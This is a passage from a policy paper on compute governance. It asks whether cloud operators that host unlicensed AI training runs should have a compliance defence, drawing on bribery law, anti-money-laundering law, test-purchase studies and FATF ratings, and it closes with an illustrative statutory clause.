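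However, determined developers can get compute in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an operator's records don't cover chips that developers own or chips that its customers rent elsewhere. A customer refused by one operator can also split its work among several operators or countries.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that dividing a run among operators would be impractical. Each new generation of models usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so a limit set just above existing models would force a developer to find more than ten capable operators. This argument depends heavily on where legislators set the limit and on the frontier staying above it. A developer that needs only 3 × 10^25 operations can stay under a limit of 10^25 by using four operators. The frontier has also not stayed above 10^26. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed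 that some of the Claude models that advanced it in 2026 took less compute than that to train.

The premise therefore holds for customers that rent a large cluster from one operator in a country that enforces the rule, but not for companies that train in their own data centres. This is a serious gap in a licensing regime, but it does not justify denying the defence to operators with outside customers.

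### What operators would do without a defence

In the incentive model, strict liability can make monitoring more expensive than ignorance. It can also lead operators to refuse lawful customers. Suppose the operator in the running example expects a $3 million profit on its $10 million rental and faces a $2 billion fine. The rental loses money on average if the chance that the customer trains unlawfully and gets caught is more than 0.15 per cent, or about 1 in 670. Few operators could be that sure of a reseller's customer. If a defence succeeded nine times out of ten, the operator could accept a risk of 1.5 per cent, and many more lawful customers would get chips.

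The case for the defence depends on the operator otherwise facing strict liability. Under a knowledge test like the one in the November 2026 export rule, an honest operator faces much less risk of liability. A legislature could also simply require operators to monitor.

American banking history suggests that penalties do more than legal protection to make firms comply. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, although customers became more evasive.

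The trade associations predicted a different harm, that heavy obligations would send customers abroad. BSA objected especially to the 2024 proposal's criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, arguing that they would make foreign cloud services more attractive. BSA was speaking for members who would have faced those penalties. Because the rule never took effect, nobody has been able to measure how many customers would have left. The prediction is plausible where a legislature has already chosen strict liability with large fines, but it is not a reason to choose strict liability.

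### Whether anyone can recognise a real programme

In the invented example with a $2 billion fine, the defence improved conduct only if judges rejected more than half of paper programmes. The studies of American employment cases suggest that judges who look mainly at documents would not reject that many. Egan and Heim expected regulators to struggle too, because operators would understand the technology better than a new agency.

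The industry's proposals show how undemanding a standard could become. i2Coalition proposed that an operator could meet its duty to identify a foreign company's owners by asking for the information at least twice in good faith, and again every year. An email would count, and the operator would be covered even if the customer never answered. Operators could also rely on customers' certifications about whether their AI models were reportable. The operator in the running example obtained the owners' names and checked them, which is more than these terms require, so a safe harbor based on them would have protected it throughout the six weeks its customer spent training the model.

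i2Coalition cited as a precedent an American rule that lets television distributors rely on certifications from programme makers. A distributor loses that protection if it "knows or should have known" that a certification is false. i2Coalition's proposal for AI models included no such exception. Adding one would matter greatly in the running example, because a court could then consider what the operator would have learned from the unread meters.

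The association argued that operators lacked the resources and expertise to tell what their customers were training. BSA likewise said that providers couldn't tell what customers used large amounts of compute for. That argument is weaker now that software has recognised training with 98 per cent accuracy in tests, though the software did much worse when the customer disguised the work.

The better answer to the objection is that a safe harbor can set technical conditions that an engineer can check, such as whether a file was encrypted, so a court need not decide anything as broad as whether a programme was adequate. Export law already has such a safe harbor. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes a 2016 amendment that protects exporters who send controlled technology to the cloud with end-to-end encryption, if they meet certain conditions.

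Courts could check similar facts in compute cases. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. In the running example, those warnings were due after about 3.6 and 5.8 days. A judge who knew little about AI could tell from a log whether they went off and what anyone did next.

BSA proposed another checkable condition. Foreign customers who use more than a set amount of compute would notify the government themselves, and operators would only check that they had done so. This would have helped in the running example, because the duty to notify would have depended on the amount of compute, not on the customer's false statement of purpose. But the threshold would have to be much lower than the 10^26 operations BSA suggested, which is about 17 times what the customer's chips performed.

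Measurable conditions also raise fewer constitutional problems in the United States. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government can probably require operators to disclose routine usage figures. Its power to require subjective assessments of what customers are building is more doubtful, and forcing operators to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech under the First Amendment.

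A defence that required operators to report customers to the authorities might conflict with the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law. BSA argued that the Act generally forbids cloud companies to give the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. If that is right, the legislature would have to amend the Act, or operators might have to break it to qualify for the defence.

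An agency with competent engineers could probably tell real programmes from those that exist only on paper, if most of its tests were measurable. It is much less certain that a jury could do so by applying the word "adequate". Operators could come to treat even measurable conditions as a formality, which is a problem for whoever drafts them.

### Too few cases to settle the standard

Although bribery is common, no British court has explained in a judgment what "adequate procedures" means after 15 years, and Italian courts took almost two decades to resolve the Impregilo case.

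Compute would probably produce far fewer cases. Among the 30 operators imagined earlier, half of which have real programmes, the authorities would detect about two violations in ten years. If one in ten went to trial, courts would deliver a verdict about every 46 years. Even if violations were ten times as common, verdicts would come four or five years apart, and a new generation of chips would usually arrive in the meantime. A ruling on how an operator should have monitored H100s might be little help to an operator that had replaced them.

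Legislators could get more cases by lowering the threshold. If it were 10^22 operations, above which Scher and colleagues would require approval, courts would see many university departments and small companies that had forgotten to apply. Their cases would help settle which records an operator has to keep, but would give much less guidance on how closely an operator should watch a skilled customer that is hiding a frontier run.

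A standard can also become clear without trials. If a regulator reviewed each of 30 programmes every two years, it would make 15 decisions a year, and it could publish its reasons with confidential details removed. i2Coalition asked for some of this in 2024, when it requested deadlines for decisions on the exemption, examples of warning signs and acceptable reseller arrangements, and a right to appeal if the department withdrew an exemption.

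This reply keeps the standard clear, but it replaces the compliance defence with something closer to an exemption granted in advance. An operator whose programme a regulator has approved relies on that approval and has little need to persuade a court after the event, as it would under a compliance defence.

### When the rare failure is the dangerous one

Parliament could accept that some bribes would get past good compliance programmes. The harm from a single bribe is usually limited, as with the £1.3 million that Ultra's joint venture paid to a consultancy in Oman. Bribes are also frequent enough that prosecutors would notice within a few years if courts excused too many companies, and Parliament could then tighten the law.

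An unlicensed frontier run may be rare, and its harm may be very large. Suppose courts excuse companies for 150 bribes a year, each of which costs the public $1 million. The total is $150 million a year. Now suppose 30 operators all have real programmes and their customers still carry out an unlicensed run every six or seven years. If one such run in 100 leads to a disaster costing $100 billion, the average harm is also $150 million a year:

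30 × 0.005 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $150 million

The averages match, but the disaster comes only about once in 670 years. In a typical decade, legislators would see one or two violations, no disaster and some well-run operators going unpunished, and they could reasonably conclude that the defence was working. They would learn otherwise only after a disaster. By then the developer might have copied the model to other countries, and nobody can reliably recall every copy.

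This comparison is an inference that uses invented figures, and people disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Someone who puts it at one in a million per run would find the remaining violations tolerable. Most unlicensed runs would presumably do no harm. The customer in the running example used about as much compute as it took to train a model that anyone can download. Excusing an operator for a run of that size is much easier to defend than excusing it for a frontier run, although compute has become a less reliable way to tell the two apart.

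Supporters of a defence can reasonably reply that liability after the event can't repair such harm either. A fine can't retrieve a copied model, and hardly any operator could pay for a $100 billion disaster. As the incentive model showed, even strict liability gives an operator too little reason to guard against harm far beyond its assets. Abolishing the defence would therefore do little to prevent the worst cases.

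The reply seems right, but it also makes the defence less important. If fines can neither prevent nor repair the worst outcomes, governments have to act before the run, by licensing developers and inspecting operators. Luo (2026) similarly argues that governments should not rely solely on liability after harm to deal with hostile operations that use AI but fall short of armed force. Luo adds that the care expected of a provider should depend on its means and its leverage over the customer.

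Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks on operators and perhaps licensing them, as some governments do for critical infrastructure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect operators' customer records, usage logs and system configurations. An inspector who found that an operator wasn't checking its usage data could order it to start before a dishonest customer arrived.

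Legislators could also withhold the defence when the harm is very large. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* offers this as an option for developers, whose safe harbor might apply only to incidents involving less than $500 million in property damage. Applied to operators, such a limit would give the largest companies a reason to take precautions beyond the required standard, since they could afford to pay well above $500 million, whereas a small operator would go bankrupt. The limit would also make protection depend partly on luck, because one of two operators with identical programmes could lose the defence if its customer's model did more damage.

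### Three alternatives

Two versions of the running example show how the alternatives differ. In the original, a careless operator checked its customer's papers but did not read its own meters. In the second, a careful operator read its meters and questioned the customer, but the customer deceived it by disguising training as model serving. The full fine is $2 billion, and a good programme reduces it by 60 per cent at the penalty stage, as it can under the American sentencing guidelines.

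| Rule | Careless operator | Careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | Probably $2 billion, if the judge looks beyond the papers | Probably nothing |
| Strict liability without a defence | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Bank-style duty to run a programme | A penalty for not reviewing usage data, possibly before the customer arrives | Nothing |
| Credit at the penalty stage only | $2 billion, or slightly less for the identity checks | $800 million |

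Under strict liability, an operator gains nothing from a sham programme, because no judge assesses programmes. But strict liability also treats the two operators alike. The careful operator has even created a record of its own suspicions, and its lawyers might reasonably advise it to ask fewer questions next time or to stop selling through resellers.

A bank-style duty distinguishes between operators without waiting for a violation. It can also influence a firm that a $2 billion fine would bankrupt anyway. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for a version of this duty in which cloud companies would verify their users and report that information to federal authorities. It says the idea has strong bipartisan support, since the Trump and Biden administrations both proposed one.

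The inspections would need funding. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, which enforces the banking duty, $229 million and funded 350 staff. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A compute regime would cost far less because it would cover so few firms. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether cloud monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable, but that doubt concerns examining what users do, and counting chip-hours is much less intrusive. Another drawback is that the duty alone doesn't make anyone pay for the harm the unlicensed model causes.

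Penalty credit reduces the effect of a judge's mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts the careless operator's paperwork as a good programme, the operator still pays $800 million, but it would pay nothing under a full defence. However, the careful operator also pays $800 million when it is deceived, so it would remain wary of customers it couldn't fully vet.

For the most dangerous runs, the bank-style duty looks best because it can expose a bad compliance programme before anyone misuses the chips, although TD Bank was under such a duty for years and largely neglected it. Penalty credit would fit alongside the duty, for the violations that still happen. A full defence would also protect careful operators, which is worthwhile mainly if it keeps chips available to lawful customers. No study has compared these rules for compute, and the ranking would change if the regulator couldn't recruit people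 who understand data centres.

### A few large operators and many small ones

The case for a broad defence is weakest for the largest operators. If customer checks applied only to the few providers that Egan and Heim had in mind, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, a regulator could review each company's programme. A general standard such as "adequate procedures" makes more sense for bribery law, which covers many thousands of companies, too many for any agency to inspect.

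Small operators would find a programme much harder to afford. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an operator that rents out 4,000 chips all year earns about $88 million, so the $12 million programme from the invented example would cost 14 per cent of its revenue, compared with 0.14 per cent for an operator with 400,000 chips. A small operator's programme would cost less than $12 million, but would still require software and at least one specialist. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, warned that the customer checks proposed in 2024 would raise costs, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. Heim and colleagues worry that such burdens could further concentrate the market among the largest cloud companies.

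Some small operators might need no programme. An operator with 400 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need almost two years to host a run of 10^25 operations, so a law with that limit could reasonably exempt it. But if the limit were 10^24, the same operator could host an unlicensed run in 72 days. i2Coalition proposed that the 2024 rule exempt services marketed and priced for individuals and small businesses. An exemption based on an operator's chips would suit a licensing regime better, because a low price is little indication of how much a customer could train.

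Other small operators could share a programme. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Cyber Threat Alliance studied a "consortium" approach through which providers might earn the 2024 exemption, according to the institute's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*. A consortium of compute operators could share software and specialist staff. If antitrust law allowed it, members could also compare records and notice a customer that was dividing a run among them. They would have little reason to be strict with one another, so an outsider would have to check the consortium's work. But inspecting one shared programme would be cheaper than inspecting 50 separate ones, and inspection is likely to matter more than any defence for firms too small to pay a large fine.

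## Designing a defence that documents alone cannot satisfy

The operator in the running example would like a court to consider only its folder of genuine documents. A few drafting choices determine whether it can win that way. Legislators have already tried most of them in bribery, banking or copyright law, and each has a drawback.

### What the operator has to prove

The burden of proof should probably fall on the operator, as it does under the UK Bribery Act. The operator holds the meter readings, access logs and correspondence, which a prosecutor would otherwise have to extract before proving anything. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, and its *Mutual Evaluations* likewise puts the onus on each country to show that its system works. Putting the burden on operators disadvantages careful ones with gaps in their records. An operator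 that loses three weeks of logs to a disk failure may lose a defence it deserved, so the law should specify which records to keep and for how long.

The operator should also have to prove that it applied its programme. Cox lost its copyright safe harbor because it hardly ever applied its own policy. A compute operator could show the warnings it followed up and the customers it refused. But it can manufacture refusals by turning away small, lawful customers whose business it won't miss. A count of refusals also means little unless the court knows how many dishonest customers the operator encountered, since 12 refusals may have come from a pool of 12 such customers or 1,200.

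### Minimum controls

An operator that lacks certain basic controls should have no defence, however good the rest of its programme is. American banking law similarly requires five parts in every bank's programme. For compute, the obvious candidates are confirming licences for large rentals, adding up each customer's use, and giving someone outside the sales team the power to suspend service. In the running example, nobody read the operator's meters, so under this rule it would lose without any argument about what "adequate" means.

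With a list of minimum controls, operators may do only what is on the list, and a trivial lapse could cost a good operator its whole defence. Italy's highest criminal court avoided that second result in Impregilo by asking whether the defect, a weak supervisory body, had caused the offence. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve joined FinCEN in proposing to focus enforcement on banks' serious failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A compute law could bar the defence when a minimum control is missing altogether, but excuse an isolated lapse in running a control if the lapse made no difference.

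The wording of the duty also matters, because checking owners against a public register establishes little if nobody verifies the entries. Nobody verified those on Britain's register when Findley, Gullo and colleagues looked at it in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), and one entry listed the owner as Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. American regulators would struggle to check an operator's ownership file against federal records, because a rule of August 2026 permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026).

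### Outside audits

An outside auditor can examine a programme every year, before anything goes wrong. But the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose next year's fee by failing the programme. Firms with sham programmes have the most to gain from a lenient auditor, as the incentive model showed.

A regulator could break this link by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and paying them from a levy on all operators. It could also have a second auditor repeat a few audits each year. The list would be short, though, since few people understand both auditing and data centres, and many of them will have worked for the operators.

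Audits also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, as TD Bank's history shows. A court should therefore ask both whether the operator passed its last audit and what it did in response.

### Reporting, renewal and remaining duties

Prompt reporting is already a condition of compliance credit in American sentencing. Making it a condition of the defence would give operators a stronger reason to report the violations they find. An operator can pay less by staying silent if reporting only reduces the fine, but it would pay no fine if reporting preserved a full defence.

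Operators might report every customer their detection software flags. Even accurate software flags mostly honest customers, so this would swamp the regulator with false reports. The duty to report should start once the operator has made brief inquiries and still has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The law would also have to limit how long those inquiries can take.

Approvals and audits need an expiry date, because a sensible control can become outdated, as Ultra's risk threshold did. Two years seems a reasonable maximum, with earlier renewal if the operator installs a new generation of chips. Renewal costs money and can be delayed if the regulator has a backlog, so an operator that applies on time should keep its protection while it waits for a decision.

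Finally, a successful defence should cancel the fine but not the operator's duties to cut off the customer, preserve the evidence and repair the control that failed. A compute law could also let courts confiscate the profit from the run, as Italian law does. Otherwise, an operator confident of its defence would have little reason to stop a lucrative run. Even a blameless operator would lose the rest of the rental, though, and a customer with no assets couldn't compensate it.

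### Global Shell Games

Test purchases show what a firm does when it doesn't know it is being tested. In *Global Shell Games*, published as a report in 2012 and a book in 2014, Findley, Nielson and Sharman used them on firms that set up shell companies, which have no business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. FATF's standards require that authorities be able to find a company's real owners. In practice, this depends on whether the firm that forms the company asks its customer for identification.

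The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails (a later paper counts 7,146) to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality, and in nearly every version asked what identity documents the firm required. They assigned the versions at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the customer and not the firm. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, he worked in government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan. In a third, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In a fourth, he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

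Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 7.8 firms in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for identification.

The table gives results for the main international sample. The replies include refusals.

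| Customer | Emails | Firms that replied | Offered a company with no identification (share of emails) | Demanded certified identification (share of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 55% | 8.7% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 8.9% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 5.4% | 37% |
| Offered extra payment | 381 | 50% | 6.0% | 28% |

Firms were less likely to reply to a suspicious customer, but those that replied asked for certified identification about as often as usual. Findley and colleagues stress that the corruption risk led fewer firms to demand it. Most of that drop in demands came from the lower reply rate, so it is safer to conclude that firms took little notice of the risk. The extra payment had a clearer effect on the firms that replied.

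To check whether silence was a polite refusal, the researchers sent a harmless message to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

American firms did especially badly. In a separate American sample, about 42 per cent of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only ten of 1,722 asked for certified ones. Telling firms about the international rule made no clear difference. Mentioning the IRS, the American tax authority, cut the share of emails that produced an offer without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, though more firms also failed to reply. Firms in Jersey and the Cayman Islands never offered a company without identification. The researchers credit licensing and inspection for results like these. This is plausible, but the study did not assign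 regulation at random.

The researchers stopped once they received an offer, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A journalist who completed purchases in 2012 found the same pattern on a tiny scale. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* recounts that a firm in Belize checked the journalist's identity and one in Delaware did not.

Findley and colleagues made about 5,400 approaches in a second round in 2020 and 2021. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, and demands for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, even though many governments had tightened their rules over the previous decade. They call the comparison tentative because the two rounds covered different sets of firms, but it shows no sign of improvement.

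The same team then tested banks, which have far larger compliance departments. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) used real shell companies with different risk profiles to ask internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, or between customers offering more and less money, which suggests that staff were following a routine rather than weighing profit against risk. If so, larger fines alone might not make compute operators more attentive.

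### Testing compute operators

A regulator could run a cheap version of this test by sending operators' sales desks enquiries from invented customers. The customers might include a university that wants 64 chips, a month-old company with unclear owners that wants 4,000, and a developer with a licence number the regulator never issued. An operator that makes all three the same offer isn't assessing risk, regardless of its written procedures.

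The operator in the running example might pass, since its sales staff collected documents. To test the meters, the regulator would have to rent chips and run a harmless training job that it declared as model serving. On 4,000 chips, reaching half the legal limit takes 3.6 days and costs about $870,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A one-day job on 64 chips costs less than $4,000. An operator could reasonably take no action over such a small customer, but its log should show that its software detected the mismatch.

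The researchers could average their results over thousands of firms, but a regulator has to judge one operator at a time. If an operator passes all ten of ten independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it passes thirty out of thirty, that upper limit falls to just under 10 per cent. A regulator therefore needs far fewer tests to identify a bad programme than to confirm a good one.

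Sales staff may also learn to recognise the testers, so the regulator would need new companies each year and should send many of its tests through resellers. It would also need legal authority to sign documents in a false name. The researchers signed nothing, because doing so would have been a crime. An operator that fails a test should be ordered to repair its programme, but not fined for hosting an unlicensed run, since no such run took place. If a real violation follows, a court should hear about the failed test.

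### FATF's two ratings

To deal with paper compliance by governments, FATF rates each country in two ways. The technical compliance rating covers whether a country has the laws and powers set out in 40 recommendations. The effectiveness rating covers 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities can find out who owns a company. Each outcome is rated high, substantial, moderate or low. Even a "moderate" rating means that the country needs major improvements, according to Isle of Man GSC's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained*.

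Countries' laws are often rated much higher than their effectiveness. FATF (2022) reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated low or moderate for preventing money laundering in the private sector, and only 10 per cent supervised firms effectively. On company ownership, 52 per cent had adequate laws and 9 per cent were substantially effective. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because FATF updates its ratings of laws after follow-up reports but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. That seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

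Two FATF evaluations from 2026 show that better laws don't guarantee better results. Türkiye fully or largely met 38 of the 40 recommendations but was rated substantial on only three of the 11 outcomes and moderate on the rest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States met only 30 recommendations but was rated high or substantial on nine outcomes. It was still rated low on ownership transparency, as it had been in 2016. A compute regulator could likewise rate the design and operation of each control separately, because a good overall mark might hide a failure in metering.

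### Operators active in several countries

FATF evaluates countries and leaves individual firms to national regulators. A compute operator might have its head office in Japan, its chips in Malaysia and a customer in the Netherlands. Malaysian inspectors can inspect the meters, while Japanese inspectors can question the people who wrote the procedures. The country with the chips could sensibly judge whether the controls worked there, and the country with the head office could judge the company-wide programme. Without an international licensing agreement, governments have no obligation to divide the work this way.

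If every country had to accept the first approval an operator obtained, operators would look for the most lenient regulator, and a government eager for data centres might provide one. FATF found that one country in ten supervised firms effectively, which suggests that many approvals would be unreliable. An operator would find it harder to influence adverse findings by choosing its regulator, but a government could use one to hurt a foreign competitor. But making an operator prove the same programme from scratch in a dozen countries would be wasteful, and some of those countries would lack the engineers to judge it.

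Countries could compromise by sharing facts and drawing their own conclusions. If Malaysian inspectors found that the meters were off from March to June, a Dutch court could accept that finding unless the operator disproved it, and decide for itself whether the defence failed. Countries might automatically recognise approvals only from regulators that an outside body had tested and rated as effective. They should also deduct fines already paid elsewhere for the same run, or one deception could cost an operator $2 billion several times over.

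### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration. It combines the choices above and doesn't come from any statute or proposal.

> 1. An operator is not liable to a fine for a customer's unlicensed training run if it proves that:
>    - (a) the regulator had approved its programme within the two years before the run;
>    - (b) if the rented chips could exceed the licensing threshold, it confirmed the customer's licence with the regulator or checked from its own readings that the customer was not training;
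>    - (c) it totalled the customer's use daily, and sent warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold to a named person who was not on its sales staff and had authority to suspend service;
>    - (d) that person recorded a reasoned decision on each warning within two days; and
>    - (e) it reported the run within three days of having reasonable grounds to suspect it.
> 2. Policies, training records and certificates do not by themselves prove any of these matters. The court must consider the results of independent audits and test purchases.
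> 3. An isolated lapse does not defeat the defence if the operator proves that the lapse did not delay discovery of the run.
> 4. In every case the operator must suspend the customer once it has reasonable grounds to suspect the run, preserve its records, correct the failure and surrender its profit from the run.
> 5. The court must accept a foreign regulator's findings of fact unless the operator disproves them. It may treat a foreign approval only as evidence.

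The operator in the running example fails on paragraph 1(b) because it neither asked for a licence nor looked at its readings. It also fails on 1(c) because it sent no warnings. Its folder of papers does not establish the defence, so it owes the full fine.

Suppose a careful operator has a customer that disguises its training. The operator's software classifies the work as model serving, and a compliance officer questions the customer after each warning and records a decision. On the tenth day, a further check shows that almost no data is leaving the chips. The officer suspends the customer that day and reports it two days later. By then the customer has performed about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, well over the limit, but the operator pays no fine. It surrenders about $700,000 of profit and loses the remaining $7.7 million of the rental.

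A third operator sends both warnings on time. Its compliance officer emails the reseller, which replies that the customer is serving a model, and the officer writes "explanation accepted" in the log twice. This satisfies paragraphs 1(c) and 1(d) with little effort, but the operator still loses under 1(b) because it relied on the reseller's word instead of its own readings. If the officer had glanced at an ambiguous power chart first, the court would have to decide whether that counted as a check. A test purchase from the previous year could help it decide, especially if the same officer had accepted the same explanation from a customer invented by the regulator.
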